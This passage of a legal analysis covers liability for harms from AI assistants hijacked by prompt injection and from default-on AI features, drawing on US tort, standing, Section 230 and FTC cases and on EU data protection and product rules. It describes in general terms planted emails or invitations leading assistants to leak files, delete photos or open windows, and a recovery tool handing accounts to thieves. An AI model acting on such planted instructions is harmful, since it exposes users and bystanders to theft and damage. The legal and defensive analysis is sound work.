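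*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reaches a similar result by comparing AI agents to independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor and lets them choose the method generally isn't liable for how they do the work. Likewise, a user who sets a goal and lets the agent choose the steps shouldn't automatically be held responsible for a dangerous step. Yao would normally hold the developer or deployer responsible for letting the agent take that step, though a user who knowingly gave the agent sweeping powers could share the blame. The case for blaming a user enrolled by default is weaker still, because that user never set a goal.

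Companies also can't avoid liability just by blaming the software. Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the system acted autonomously.

The criminal's share of the fault can matter more than all the others. Suppose a victim loses $10,000, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the thief, 25% to the deployer and 5% to the victim. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the deployer owes $2,500 and the victim will probably never collect the thief's $7,000. The deployer could owe $9,500 in a state where it must also cover what the thief can't pay.

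A deployer would be unwise to count on a jury blaming the hacker. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a law firm, describes a Georgia case in which a man was shot outside a CVS pharmacy and the jury put 95% of the fault on CVS, 5% on the victim and none on the gunman. The state's supreme court had doubts about this split but let it stand, because CVS had agreed to jury instructions that covered only "negligence" and the shooting could have been intentional.

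### Should the cheapest cost avoider pay?

Some scholars want a clearer rule. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that losses should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972, he and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A court makes that party pay and lets it decide which precautions are worthwhile, so the court doesn't have to decide that itself.

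For a faulty recovery tool, the cheapest cost avoider is the company. Users can turn off an unwanted feature in a few clicks, but they first have to learn about the danger and find the setting. If that takes each of 100 million people a minute, and a minute of their time is worth 25 cents, the total cost is $25 million, compared with $700,000 for the company's identity check in the earlier example.

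The cheapest cost avoider test gives less guidance when two parties need to act together. A model developer can make planted instructions less likely to work, and a deployer can limit the damage when they work. If the deployer bears the whole loss, the developer has less reason to improve the model, unless their contract makes the developer share the loss. A company could also have to pay after taking every sensible precaution, which would make the test a form of strict liability. And if a victim were the cheapest cost avoider, she would bear a loss that a criminal had caused.

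### A duty not to enable cybercrime

In 2005, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig proposed a new civil wrong, the *negligent enablement of cybercrime*. It would make software companies liable when defects in their products let criminals exploit known vulnerabilities. It could help victims of crimes that exploit AI features because it directly addresses the company's part in the crime, whether or not a judge considers the company a keeper of data.

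The idea of liability for enabling others' wrongs has some support in the Restatement. Under section 19, which Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's improper conduct. But they object to treating this as a general basis for liability because, in their view, courts have held people responsible for enabling others' wrongs only on a limited set of grounds, not for carelessness alone. They were criticising the Restatement, but the objection applies equally to a new tort based on enablement. Locksmiths, phone companies and email providers all enable crimes that they could foresee in a general way.

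The judges who first rejected the *Dittman* claim feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits", costs that could put organisations out of business, and money spent on security that could never stop every breach. They also saw the hacked companies as victims. Judge Musmanno, who dissented in the intermediate appeals court, rightly replied that a precaution doesn't have to prevent all harm to be worth requiring.

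The word "known" would cause a further problem for AI. If prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent, counted as a known vulnerability, almost any assistant that reads email could make its deployer liable. The proposal would work better if it based liability on whether the company had sensibly limited what a fooled assistant could do.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a standard of care written specifically for AI agents. A system would meet the "Reasonable Agent Standard" if it did four things:

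1. Before a high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, it describes the action and gets confirmation.
2. When it makes a recommendation, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During longer tasks, it regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
4. It keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

The main advantage is that a court can see whether a product has these features without studying how its model works. The fourth requirement would also help victims who can't prove what happened. Yao suggests that when records are missing, courts could draw conclusions against the company that controlled them, or make it disprove the victim's account. The drawback is that criminals would also want to steal detailed logs of what an assistant has read.

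The first requirement would stop many prompt injection attacks, since the customer could refuse to send her bank statements to a stranger. But Yao designed the standard mainly for agents that go further than their users wanted. Meta's recovery tool could have met the first and third requirements while helping a thief, because the thief would have confirmed the request and the tool was doing what the thief wanted. To cover this case, the standard would have to require confirmation from the account holder.

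Companies might also add the features without making them work, for example by using confirmation screens that people click through unread. Yao acknowledges that the regular checks are costly and imperfect, and asks only for checks in proportion to the risk. That is sensible, but it again requires weighing costs and benefits, which a clear list might have avoided.

Under the standard, a user can give up some of this protection by letting an agent act without asking her first. Her choice counts against her only if it is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A default set by the company would not meet those conditions. Even a choice that did would affect only her claim for her own losses, so her brother could still sue if the agent sent out a copy of his passport.

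## Why have users' lawsuits over AI defaults and hijacked accounts struggled?

A victim can have a good negligence claim and still never get a court to consider it, because she may first have to show that she has suffered a kind of harm the court can deal with and that neither a contract nor a statute protects the company. Users have lost on several of these preliminary points in 2026. No judge in the cases below has decided whether the company was careful enough.

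### Risks that have not yet caused harm

A US federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff shows a concrete injury, a requirement called *standing*. The leading case on risks that haven't yet caused harm is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses a service that checked customers' names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez was one of them, and he found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

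Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of the files to businesses and kept the other 6,332 in its own records. The Court held that only the first group could claim damages. It compared the unsent files to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in her desk drawer. A risk that never led to harm doesn't by itself justify damages. A court can still issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, if a future harm is imminent and serious enough.

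Suppose a flaw in an email assistant exposes a million mailboxes for four months, and thieves get into 500 of them before the company repairs it. The 500 customers whose mailboxes were broken into have standing to sue, but the other 999,500, who ran the same risk, have no claim for damages. Once the flaw is repaired, an injunction would have nothing to stop. Oberdiek's argument that a risk can wrong people even if no harm follows would be of little help to them in federal court.

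Stolen data that nobody has misused yet is a harder case. In 2022, a federal appeals court let a former employee of ExecuPharm sue after a ransomware gang published her records on the dark web, even though she couldn't point to any fraud. If he learned of the theft, the brother whose passport scan a thief copied from his sister's mailbox could make a similar argument.

### What Gemini could read and what it did read

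The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* objected to Google switching on Gemini by default. They sued under several statutes, including California's wiretapping law and the federal Stored Communications Act, and listed kinds of financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" found in their accounts. Judge Wise ruled on 7 July 2026 that they lacked standing because they did "not identify what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used", as Wen quotes the order.

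This application of *TransUnion* is hard to fault, because a mailbox that Gemini could open but never did is much like the credit file that TransUnion never sent to anyone.

These plaintiffs needed evidence before they had the right to ask for it. Google has the records of what Gemini opened, and plaintiffs usually get to see a company's internal records only after their case has survived a motion to dismiss. According to Reuters, the judge mentioned signs they might have noticed themselves, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions, but software could read a letter from a hospital without producing either.

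Gmail users may still have better evidence than the first complaint offered. If a Gemini summary appears above an email, Gemini evidently processed that email, and the user can take a screenshot of the summary. She would then have to persuade the judge that the processing injured her.

A 2025 appeals ruling, *Popa v. Microsoft*, has made it harder to establish standing in California's federal courts. It denied standing to a woman whose clicks on a pet supplies website Microsoft's software had recorded, because the recording revealed nothing very private. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), on a case about food bank websites, reports that courts now want facts showing that "highly offensive" information was disclosed. Most mailboxes contain something more sensitive than pet supply orders, so email users could probably meet this test by naming particular messages,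 but they would have to tell a court about messages they wanted to keep private.

Wen concludes that alleging what an AI tool could do is not enough, and that this principle may apply broadly. But she works for a firm that defends companies in such cases, and a single trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. The ruling also wasn't final. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the users had filed an amended complaint accusing Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan private emails, messages and video chats while presenting the feature as opt-in. If the users can connect this to particular messages, they will have answered the judge's main objection. There seems to have been no ruling on the new complaint by early December.

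### Could the users just switch it off?

The plaintiffs also asked for an injunction. Judge Wise refused because they faced no "real or immediate threat", particularly as they could disable the feature.

The plaintiffs knew about Gemini by the time they sued, but anyone who sues over a hidden setting knows enough to change it. If courts always refuse an injunction for that reason, nobody can obtain one for the customers who haven't noticed the feature, who need it most. There are probably many of them, because people rarely change defaults.

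Gmail users seeking an injunction might be able to rely on *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark*, a 2018 appeals ruling. A woman had bought wipes labelled "flushable" and claimed that they weren't. Although she was now wary of the label, the court let her seek an injunction because she still couldn't trust it the next time she shopped. Gmail users could argue that they can't trust a setting that they allege Google has already changed once without telling them. The comparison is imperfect because they can check the setting at any time, while she would have had to buy the wipes again to find out whether the label was true.

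Turning Gemini off also does nothing about mail it has already read, though that is a matter for damages, not an injunction.

Some people, such as the brother or the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts, can't turn the feature off, so a court couldn't tell them to do so. They would still need to show a real threat. That would be harder for the brother than for a Gmail user because he can't see what his sister's assistant does with his letters.

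### Isgur v. Meta

People who have lost an account can at least point to something that happened to them. Sara Isgur of San Diego lost her Facebook account to hackers within minutes in June 2023, according to her lawyer's complaint (Persinger, 2024, *Class Action Complaint*). She couldn't complete Meta's automated recovery steps because the hackers had changed her email address and phone number. She reported the theft through her partner's account and wrote to Meta's headquarters, but nobody replied. Meanwhile, the hackers used her account to try to get money from her friends and family.

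No AI feature let these hackers in, but the case is relevant because it tests what a platform owes people with hijacked accounts, and Isgur had the problem that Meta's AI recovery tool was later meant to solve. Persinger blames mass layoffs in 2022 and 2023, which she says left users with ineffective automated support. She notes that account-takeover complaints to New York's attorney general rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. The layoffs may have contributed, but those two figures don't show how much of the increase came after them.

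Isgur sued for breach of contract and under California's unfair competition law, not for negligence. In Facebook's terms of service, Meta says it works hard to maintain the security of its products. The same terms limit a user's recovery to $100 or the amount she paid Meta in the past year, whichever is more, including for negligence.

On 26 January 2026, Judge William Orrick dismissed hacked Facebook users' claims against Meta, with permission to amend them, because the users hadn't identified a promise that Meta had broken (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit*, 2026). He also wrote that he could infer an injury from the complaint, but that the users hadn't stated it directly (Mealey's, *Hacked Facebook Account Plaintiffs Don't Plead Meta Broke A Promise, Judge Says*, 2026). But he rejected Meta's argument that the terms "definitively preclude any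 of plaintiffs’ causes of action" (quoted in MLex, *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight*, 2026).

A promise to "work hard" is difficult to break, because a company can work hard and still fail. The users have since made a more specific argument, that they are entitled to delete the photos and posts they licensed to Meta and so end the licence. Someone locked out of her account can't delete anything, so Meta keeps using her data and she can't object. *Judge likely to advance class action over hacked Facebook accounts* (Attridge, 2026) reports their claim that Meta intentionally keeps them out to profit from the data. According to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026), Meta replied in April that its terms guarantee neither access to an account nor an unconditional right to delete data.

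At a hearing on 15 July, Orrick indicated that the claims were likely to go forward (Yuan, 2026, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*). No later step has been reported. If he lets them proceed, the users will be able to demand evidence from Meta but will still have to prove their case.

The people whose Instagram accounts were hijacked through the recovery tool have a simpler case to make, since Meta has acknowledged that its system sent reset links it should not have sent. The same vague promises could still weaken a contract claim. The brother couldn't bring a contract claim because he has no contract with the company that runs his sister's assistant, but for the same reason he never accepted a $100 limit.

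### Arbitration clauses and purely financial losses

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who had objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Facebook's terms, as Persinger quotes them, send disputes to court, so Isgur doesn't face this obstacle. Users of other services may, depending on the terms they agreed to. Bystanders usually aren't bound by an arbitration clause because they never agreed to one.

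The economic loss rule, which blocks many negligence claims over lost money alone, also applies in California. After a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles, local businesses sued over income they lost when customers moved away. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, although the losses were real and easy to foresee. The court worried that it would have no sensible place to cut off liability, since a shop that loses customers buys less from its suppliers, who then lose money as well.

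That worry is weaker when a company gives hijackers access to a known set of accounts. Meta counted 20,225 such accounts, all belonging to its own users. Bystanders are much more like the suppliers in the gas leak case, because nobody knows how many there are or how much each has lost.

### Section 230 and the company's own AI

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for content that other people provide. If a scammer posts a lie on Facebook, the victim can normally sue the scammer but not Meta. A company loses this protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal.

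*Bouck v. Meta* tested whether a company's own AI tools can count as such a contribution. Scammers placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financial figures seemed to endorse investment groups. In these WhatsApp groups, they persuaded people to buy shares in a Chinese company while accomplices were secretly selling. The share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the investors say they lost over $300 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026).

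The investors said that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for improving advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on Tushnet's blog, describes a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added its own sales talk, including a line about no longer living from paycheck to paycheck. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because, if the allegations were true, Meta's AI had created some of the false content. He also allowed the negligence claim to proceed.

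The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs had complained that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' ads, not that its AI helped make them. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), interprets the two rulings to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover new material a model produces, as opposed to text it repeats word for word.

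On that reading, Section 230 probably protects a company whose email assistant only displays a stranger's phishing message, because the lie is somebody else's. If the assistant writes in its own summary that the customer's bank wants her to call a certain number, the company has helped to create the lie. Resetting a password for a thief isn't publishing content, so Section 230 looks like a weak defence for Meta in claims over its recovery tool.

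Meta had also argued that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software, not people, reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman's blog rightly objects that he skipped a difficult question about when a company knows what its software has processed. Even so, a deployer shouldn't count on escaping responsibility by arguing that no employee reviewed the content.

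The investors' success lasted less than three months. A federal law bars large class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities. Meta argued that this law applied if its AI had helped write the false advertisements. Seeborg agreed on 11 June, so the same argument that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense ended the lawsuit. Another judge dismissed two related cases in July for the same reason, and those investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

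This last obstacle applies only to securities, so someone with a hijacked Instagram account wouldn't face it. The March ruling is the more useful one for her, although it doesn't bind other judges and Seeborg had to assume the allegations were true.

### Passers-by and Google's cameras

Bystanders have also started suing over AI features. In the summer of 2026, Virginia residents filed a proposed class action over Google's Nest security cameras and doorbells. They allege that the devices use AI to scan the faces of passersby and store their "faceprints" without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports on a second, later suit that refers to millions of passersby.

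These are privacy complaints, since nobody claims a hacker took the faceprints. But the plaintiffs are in much the same position as the brother, because the homeowner controls the camera's settings.

They also allege that the cameras do scan faces, not just that they could. That should help with the objection in *Thele*, if each plaintiff can show that a particular camera scanned her. A neighbour who passes the same doorbell every morning has a reasonable chance of showing this, but someone who once walked down an unfamiliar street may not know there was a camera, let alone whose it was.

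### Do these limits stop the right cases?

The best argument for a strict standing rule is that companies can face very large claims even when nobody was harmed. California's wiretapping law lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Ten million Gmail users could demand $50 billion over a feature that may not have harmed any of them. Faced with even a small chance of losing that much, a company might pay to settle a weak case or withdraw a useful feature. The lawyers would make a lot of money, but most users would gain little. Requiring plaintiffs to name something that happened to them is a sensible protection against this.

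The same rules work badly when a company causes many people a small loss each. If a carelessly designed feature costs a million customers $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. As Judge Richard Posner wrote in an earlier consumer case, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A class action solves this by combining the claims, but only if a judge accepts that they are similar enough to decide together.

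Users also lose when they try to form a class. In the food bank case, the judge rejected a class of everyone in the US who had used the websites in the past year, because many visitors would never have sent the kind of information at issue. In June 2026, a judge let most of the users' claims continue in a long-running dispute over data collection in Google's Chrome browser, but the users were pursuing them individually because they had failed to form a class (Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*). An email company could similarly argue that its assistant had read different things in every mailbox. If each of the 20,225 Instagram victims could recover at most $100, their combined claims of about $2 million might interest a law firm, but a single $100 claim would not.

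Users have some ways around these limits. State courts don't have to follow the federal standing rule, and Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the decision might simply send such cases to them. Facebook's terms allow suits in a California state court. Regulators can also act without showing that they were injured themselves.

Federal judges could also deal with the evidence problem without giving up the standing rule. They can order a company to hand over limited information when their power to hear a case depends on it. In *Thele*, the judge could have ordered Google to produce only the records of what Gemini had done in the plaintiffs' own accounts. Those records would have given the plaintiffs the facts the judge found missing, unless they showed that Gemini had never opened the plaintiffs' mail, in which case the lawsuit could have ended there. Bystanders'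 cases would be more complicated because the records would concern someone else's mailbox. The brother would need a way to search for his own letters without reading the rest of his sister's mail.

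## What do consumer, data protection and product liability rules require?

A US regulator can act against a company before any customer has proved a loss. In the European Union, a company may have to prove that its security was adequate, or pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. These rules could help people whose negligence or privacy claims fail, though some of the rules are so new that courts have not yet applied them.

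### Unfair practices under the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code, empowers it to stop companies from using "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it would call a practice unfair only if the resulting injury met three tests:

- The injury is substantial.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
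- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Congress wrote these tests into the Act in 1994. Beales (2003), a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes the "rise, fall, and resurrection" of the agency's power to prohibit unfair practices. In the late 1970s, the FTC used this power to propose limits on television advertising to children, and Congress responded by restricting the agency. The three tests are partly meant to prevent the FTC from banning practices merely because its officials dislike them.

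An injury can be substantial if many people each lose a little, or if a practice creates a significant risk of concrete harm. This test is easier to meet than standing, the injury requirement that stopped the Gmail users in federal court. If a flaw exposed a million mailboxes and thieves got into 500, the FTC could consider all one million.

Whether people could have avoided the injury depends on how the feature reached them. A customer who turned on an email assistant after a clear warning could have left it off. If the company turned it on for her, she could avoid the risk only if she knew about the assistant and had a reason to look for the setting. An Instagram user whose account a recovery tool could reset had no setting for that tool. Meta could argue that two-factor authentication would have kept the intruders out, but few people would expect to need it against Meta's own support tool.

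The facts of *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 appeals ruling, closely resemble the Instagram takeovers. Neovi ran a website for creating cheques and did too little to check whether its users had a right to the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters used it to write cheques on strangers' accounts. Users created about 155,000 cheques, worth more than $400 million, from accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud. Many victims had never dealt with Neovi, but the court still held it responsible for an unfair practice. The ruling helps reachable account holders, and probably bystanders too.

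Weighing harm against benefits works much like the Hand formula. Meta would struggle to name a benefit of sending reset links to unverified addresses. An email company that switches on an assistant by default can point to the time it saves millions of people, so the FTC would have a much weaker case against that default alone.

Herrine, in *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, writes that for four decades officials of both parties saw consumer protection as a way to promote informed choice. On that view, an email company can do a lot for its own customers with a clear notice and an easy off switch. Those measures can't help the brother, because he isn't choosing anything. Herrine also writes that regulators have more recently shifted towards justifying their actions by other values, which would leave more room to protect people like him.

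*FTC v. Wyndham* confirmed that the FTC can use the unfairness test against poor security. Hackers broke into the hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham argued that it was itself a victim and that nobody had told it which standard to meet.

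A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It held that a criminal's involvement doesn't excuse a company from responsibility for harm it could have foreseen, and that the Act gave Wyndham fair notice that a court would weigh the cost of better security against the expected harm. The court assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, and the parties settled that December.

In a more recent case, the FTC alleged that GoDaddy, a large web hosting company, had neglected updates and monitoring, and that intruders had got into its customers' websites between 2019 and 2022. The intruders redirected some visitors to malicious sites, so the failures also endangered people who were not GoDaddy's customers. The FTC's order, finalised in May 2025, requires GoDaddy to run a full security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years.

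Orders like this improve a company's future security but rarely compensate its victims. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without specifying what LabMD had to do or stop doing. An order about an AI support tool should therefore name the missing precaution, such as checking the email address against the one on file.

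### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316, has barred companies from defending themselves by saying that their AI acted autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. The victim still has to prove negligence or another legal claim, and the company can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. Meta could therefore blame the hackers, or a victim who hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

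These are also the arguments a deployer would most likely want to make. If a stranger's email steers an assistant, the company can blame the criminal who sent it and has little need to claim that the assistant acted on its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that state law already made people responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. The state's labour federation supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The bill will probably have less effect on cases involving hijacked assistants than either side's efforts would suggest.

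### Data protection: defaults, security and compensation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data a company processes, even if they aren't its customers. If the email customer and her brother both live in France, the GDPR covers the passport scan he sent her. She doesn't have to comply herself, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the company that runs her assistant does.

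Unless the user chooses otherwise, Article 25 allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much data the company uses, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. An assistant that searches ten years of mail to summarise today's messages would be hard to defend.

The article doesn't plainly forbid switching an assistant on by default. A company could argue that its purpose is to answer questions about the whole mailbox, which requires processing all of it. A regulator could reply that the customer signed up to send and receive email, and that the company can't make extra processing necessary just by adding a feature.

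Google's help pages have listed the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan as places where Gmail's "smart features" are off by default. This shows that Google can run the same service with a more protective default, though it doesn't prove that the GDPR requires one.

Regulators have already used Article 25 against a feature that outsiders abused. By default, Facebook let anyone find an account by its phone number. Outsiders tried huge quantities of numbers and collected the matching profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million in November 2022. This non-AI feature raised much the same issue as added AI features, because most users had never decided that strangers should be able to look them up this way.

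Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage, including distress, because a company broke the regulation. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the damage.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court issued the main ruling on hacking. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about millions of people. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ*, reports that several people who feared misuse of their data sued. One of them claimed about €510, although nobody had yet misused the data.

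In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a hack is enough to presume that security was inadequate. The Advocate General, who advises the EU court, thought it was not, CEE Legal Matters reports, and the judges agreed with him on that point. But they also held that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate, and that it can't avoid paying compensation merely because the attackers were outsiders. A well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage, according to the EU court's *Cybercrime* (2023).

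A victim of a hijacked assistant is in a much better position under European law than under US law. In a European claim over a leak, the company has to show which precautions it took and why they were adequate. In the US, the Gmail users lost partly because they couldn't say what Gemini had read. If Meta's recovery tool had sent a French user's reset link to a stranger, Meta would struggle to show that its security was appropriate.

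Claimants can still lose. In January 2024 the same court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't enough for compensation. An electronics shop had given a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them within half an hour without reading them. Payments can also be small. In the Facebook phone number case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in November 2024 that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable. That would cover little of a claimant's legal fees. But the leak affected about six million people in Germany, so Meta would owe about €600 million if they all claimed successfully.

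The brother may also have a right to be told about the theft. If a data breach is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR requires the company responsible for the data to tell them, not just its customers. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead. An email company might have to make one for bystanders whose addresses it can't easily match to the stolen letters.

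In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

### The new Product Liability Directive

If a phone charger explodes, the owner has to prove only that the charger was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) clearly extends this principle to software, including AI systems and online services, whether or not the customer pays for it.

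Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies market or put into service after that date, so it does not yet cover any assistant launched by early December.

Adding AI to an old product may bring it under the new rules. If an update substantially changes a product, the directive treats it as a new product. An update counts as substantial if, for example, it changes what the product does in a way the company's first risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new hazard. If an email service only delivered messages, adding an agent that acts on emails from strangers seems to meet both conditions. Courts will have to decide how broadly the directive applies to such updates, but a company that adds such an agent in January 2027 should expect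 the new rules to apply.

A company that sells an assistant under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm supplied the model. If the model itself was defective, both firms can be liable for the full damage, and the victim can choose which to sue.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a security vulnerability can make it defective. A warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A court could therefore consider Microsoft's notice that planted text can mislead its agents, but the notice wouldn't be enough to rule out a defect.

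A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science at the time. This defence would rarely work for prompt injection, because researchers already know about the problem. It wouldn't matter that they can't fully solve it, since the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered. The company would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect an assistant to resist every attack, and that its assistant had sensible limits on what it could do if an attack succeeded.

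The directive also deals with several excuses that users have met elsewhere:

- **Criminals:** the company's liability doesn't shrink because an outsider exploited the defect.
- **Later updates:** the company remains liable for a defect that its own update introduces, or that it leaves open by failing to supply a necessary security update.
- **Small print:** a contract can't limit the compensation, so a $100 cap like the one in Facebook's terms would have no effect.
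- **Missing evidence:** if a victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

A victim's own negligence can still reduce her compensation, for example if she failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

#### Which losses count?

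The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. A customer can claim if a planted email makes an assistant delete her family photographs and she has no backup. She can probably also claim for a floor ruined by rain if a calendar invitation makes the assistant open her windows during a storm.

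The directive doesn't cover a data leak or a financial loss on its own. If a thief copies the brother's passport scan, nothing the directive protects is damaged, because the original file is still in his sister's mailbox. If the thief then borrows €5,000 in the brother's name, the loss is purely financial. The brother would have a claim under the directive only if the theft caused an illness that a doctor could diagnose, or another kind of damage the directive lists. For the leak itself, he has to rely on the GDPR.

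ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that spend money. It reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive would not make a seller pay for them. The new rules therefore offer little remedy for the thefts that researchers have demonstrated most often, although they are strict about damage that email assistants seldom cause.

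### Secure by default, from December 2027

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that apply before anything goes wrong. Manufacturers must deliver products with a "secure by default" configuration and design them to limit their attack surface. European lawmakers also accept default-on features that protect people, since the Act requires manufacturers, where appropriate, to have security updates install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out.

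The Act doesn't specify whether an AI assistant must be off by default. A regulator could argue that an assistant nobody has asked for needlessly adds to the attack surface. The company could answer that a well-protected assistant is secure even if it starts on. The requirement is clearer about what the assistant can do once it is on, for example whether it starts with access to every folder on the computer.

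Most of these duties apply only from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and send a full notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must then submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

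If Meta's recovery tool had been part of a covered product that September, Meta would have had to warn the authorities within a day of learning about the attacks. But this duty would not have applied to EchoLeak and ReLeak if, as the researchers believed, nobody had exploited them.

The Act covers "products with digital elements", but online services only partly. It covers an email app on a phone, along with the manufacturer's own servers if the app needs them to work. It generally doesn't cover an email service that people use only through a website, though other EU security rules may apply. The same assistant could therefore be covered in the app but not in the browser, even though it reads the same mailbox and a stranger can attack it with the same email.

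The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but it could help them claim it under the Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a product is presumed defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

### The AI Act and hijacked agents

The EU AI Act does little about hijacked AI assistants. It also uses "deployer" in a narrower sense. When an accounting firm's staff use an email assistant, for example, the firm is the deployer and the company that sells the assistant is the provider.

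Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt found in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act doesn't require deployers, as it defines them, to "anticipate or mitigate novel malicious applications of autonomous agents", including agents that outsiders have hijacked. Even for high-risk systems, the accounting firm's main duties are to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. The three authors find this worrying because deployers choose which tools and permissions an agent gets, and may have the most control over it in practice.

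Providers of high-risk systems must also make them resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's list of attacks suits agents poorly, because it concentrates on tampering with training data, models and individual inputs. The list does include inputs designed to make a model go wrong, which could reasonably cover a planted email. That category fits less well when an attacker leads an agent through several steps that each look harmless.

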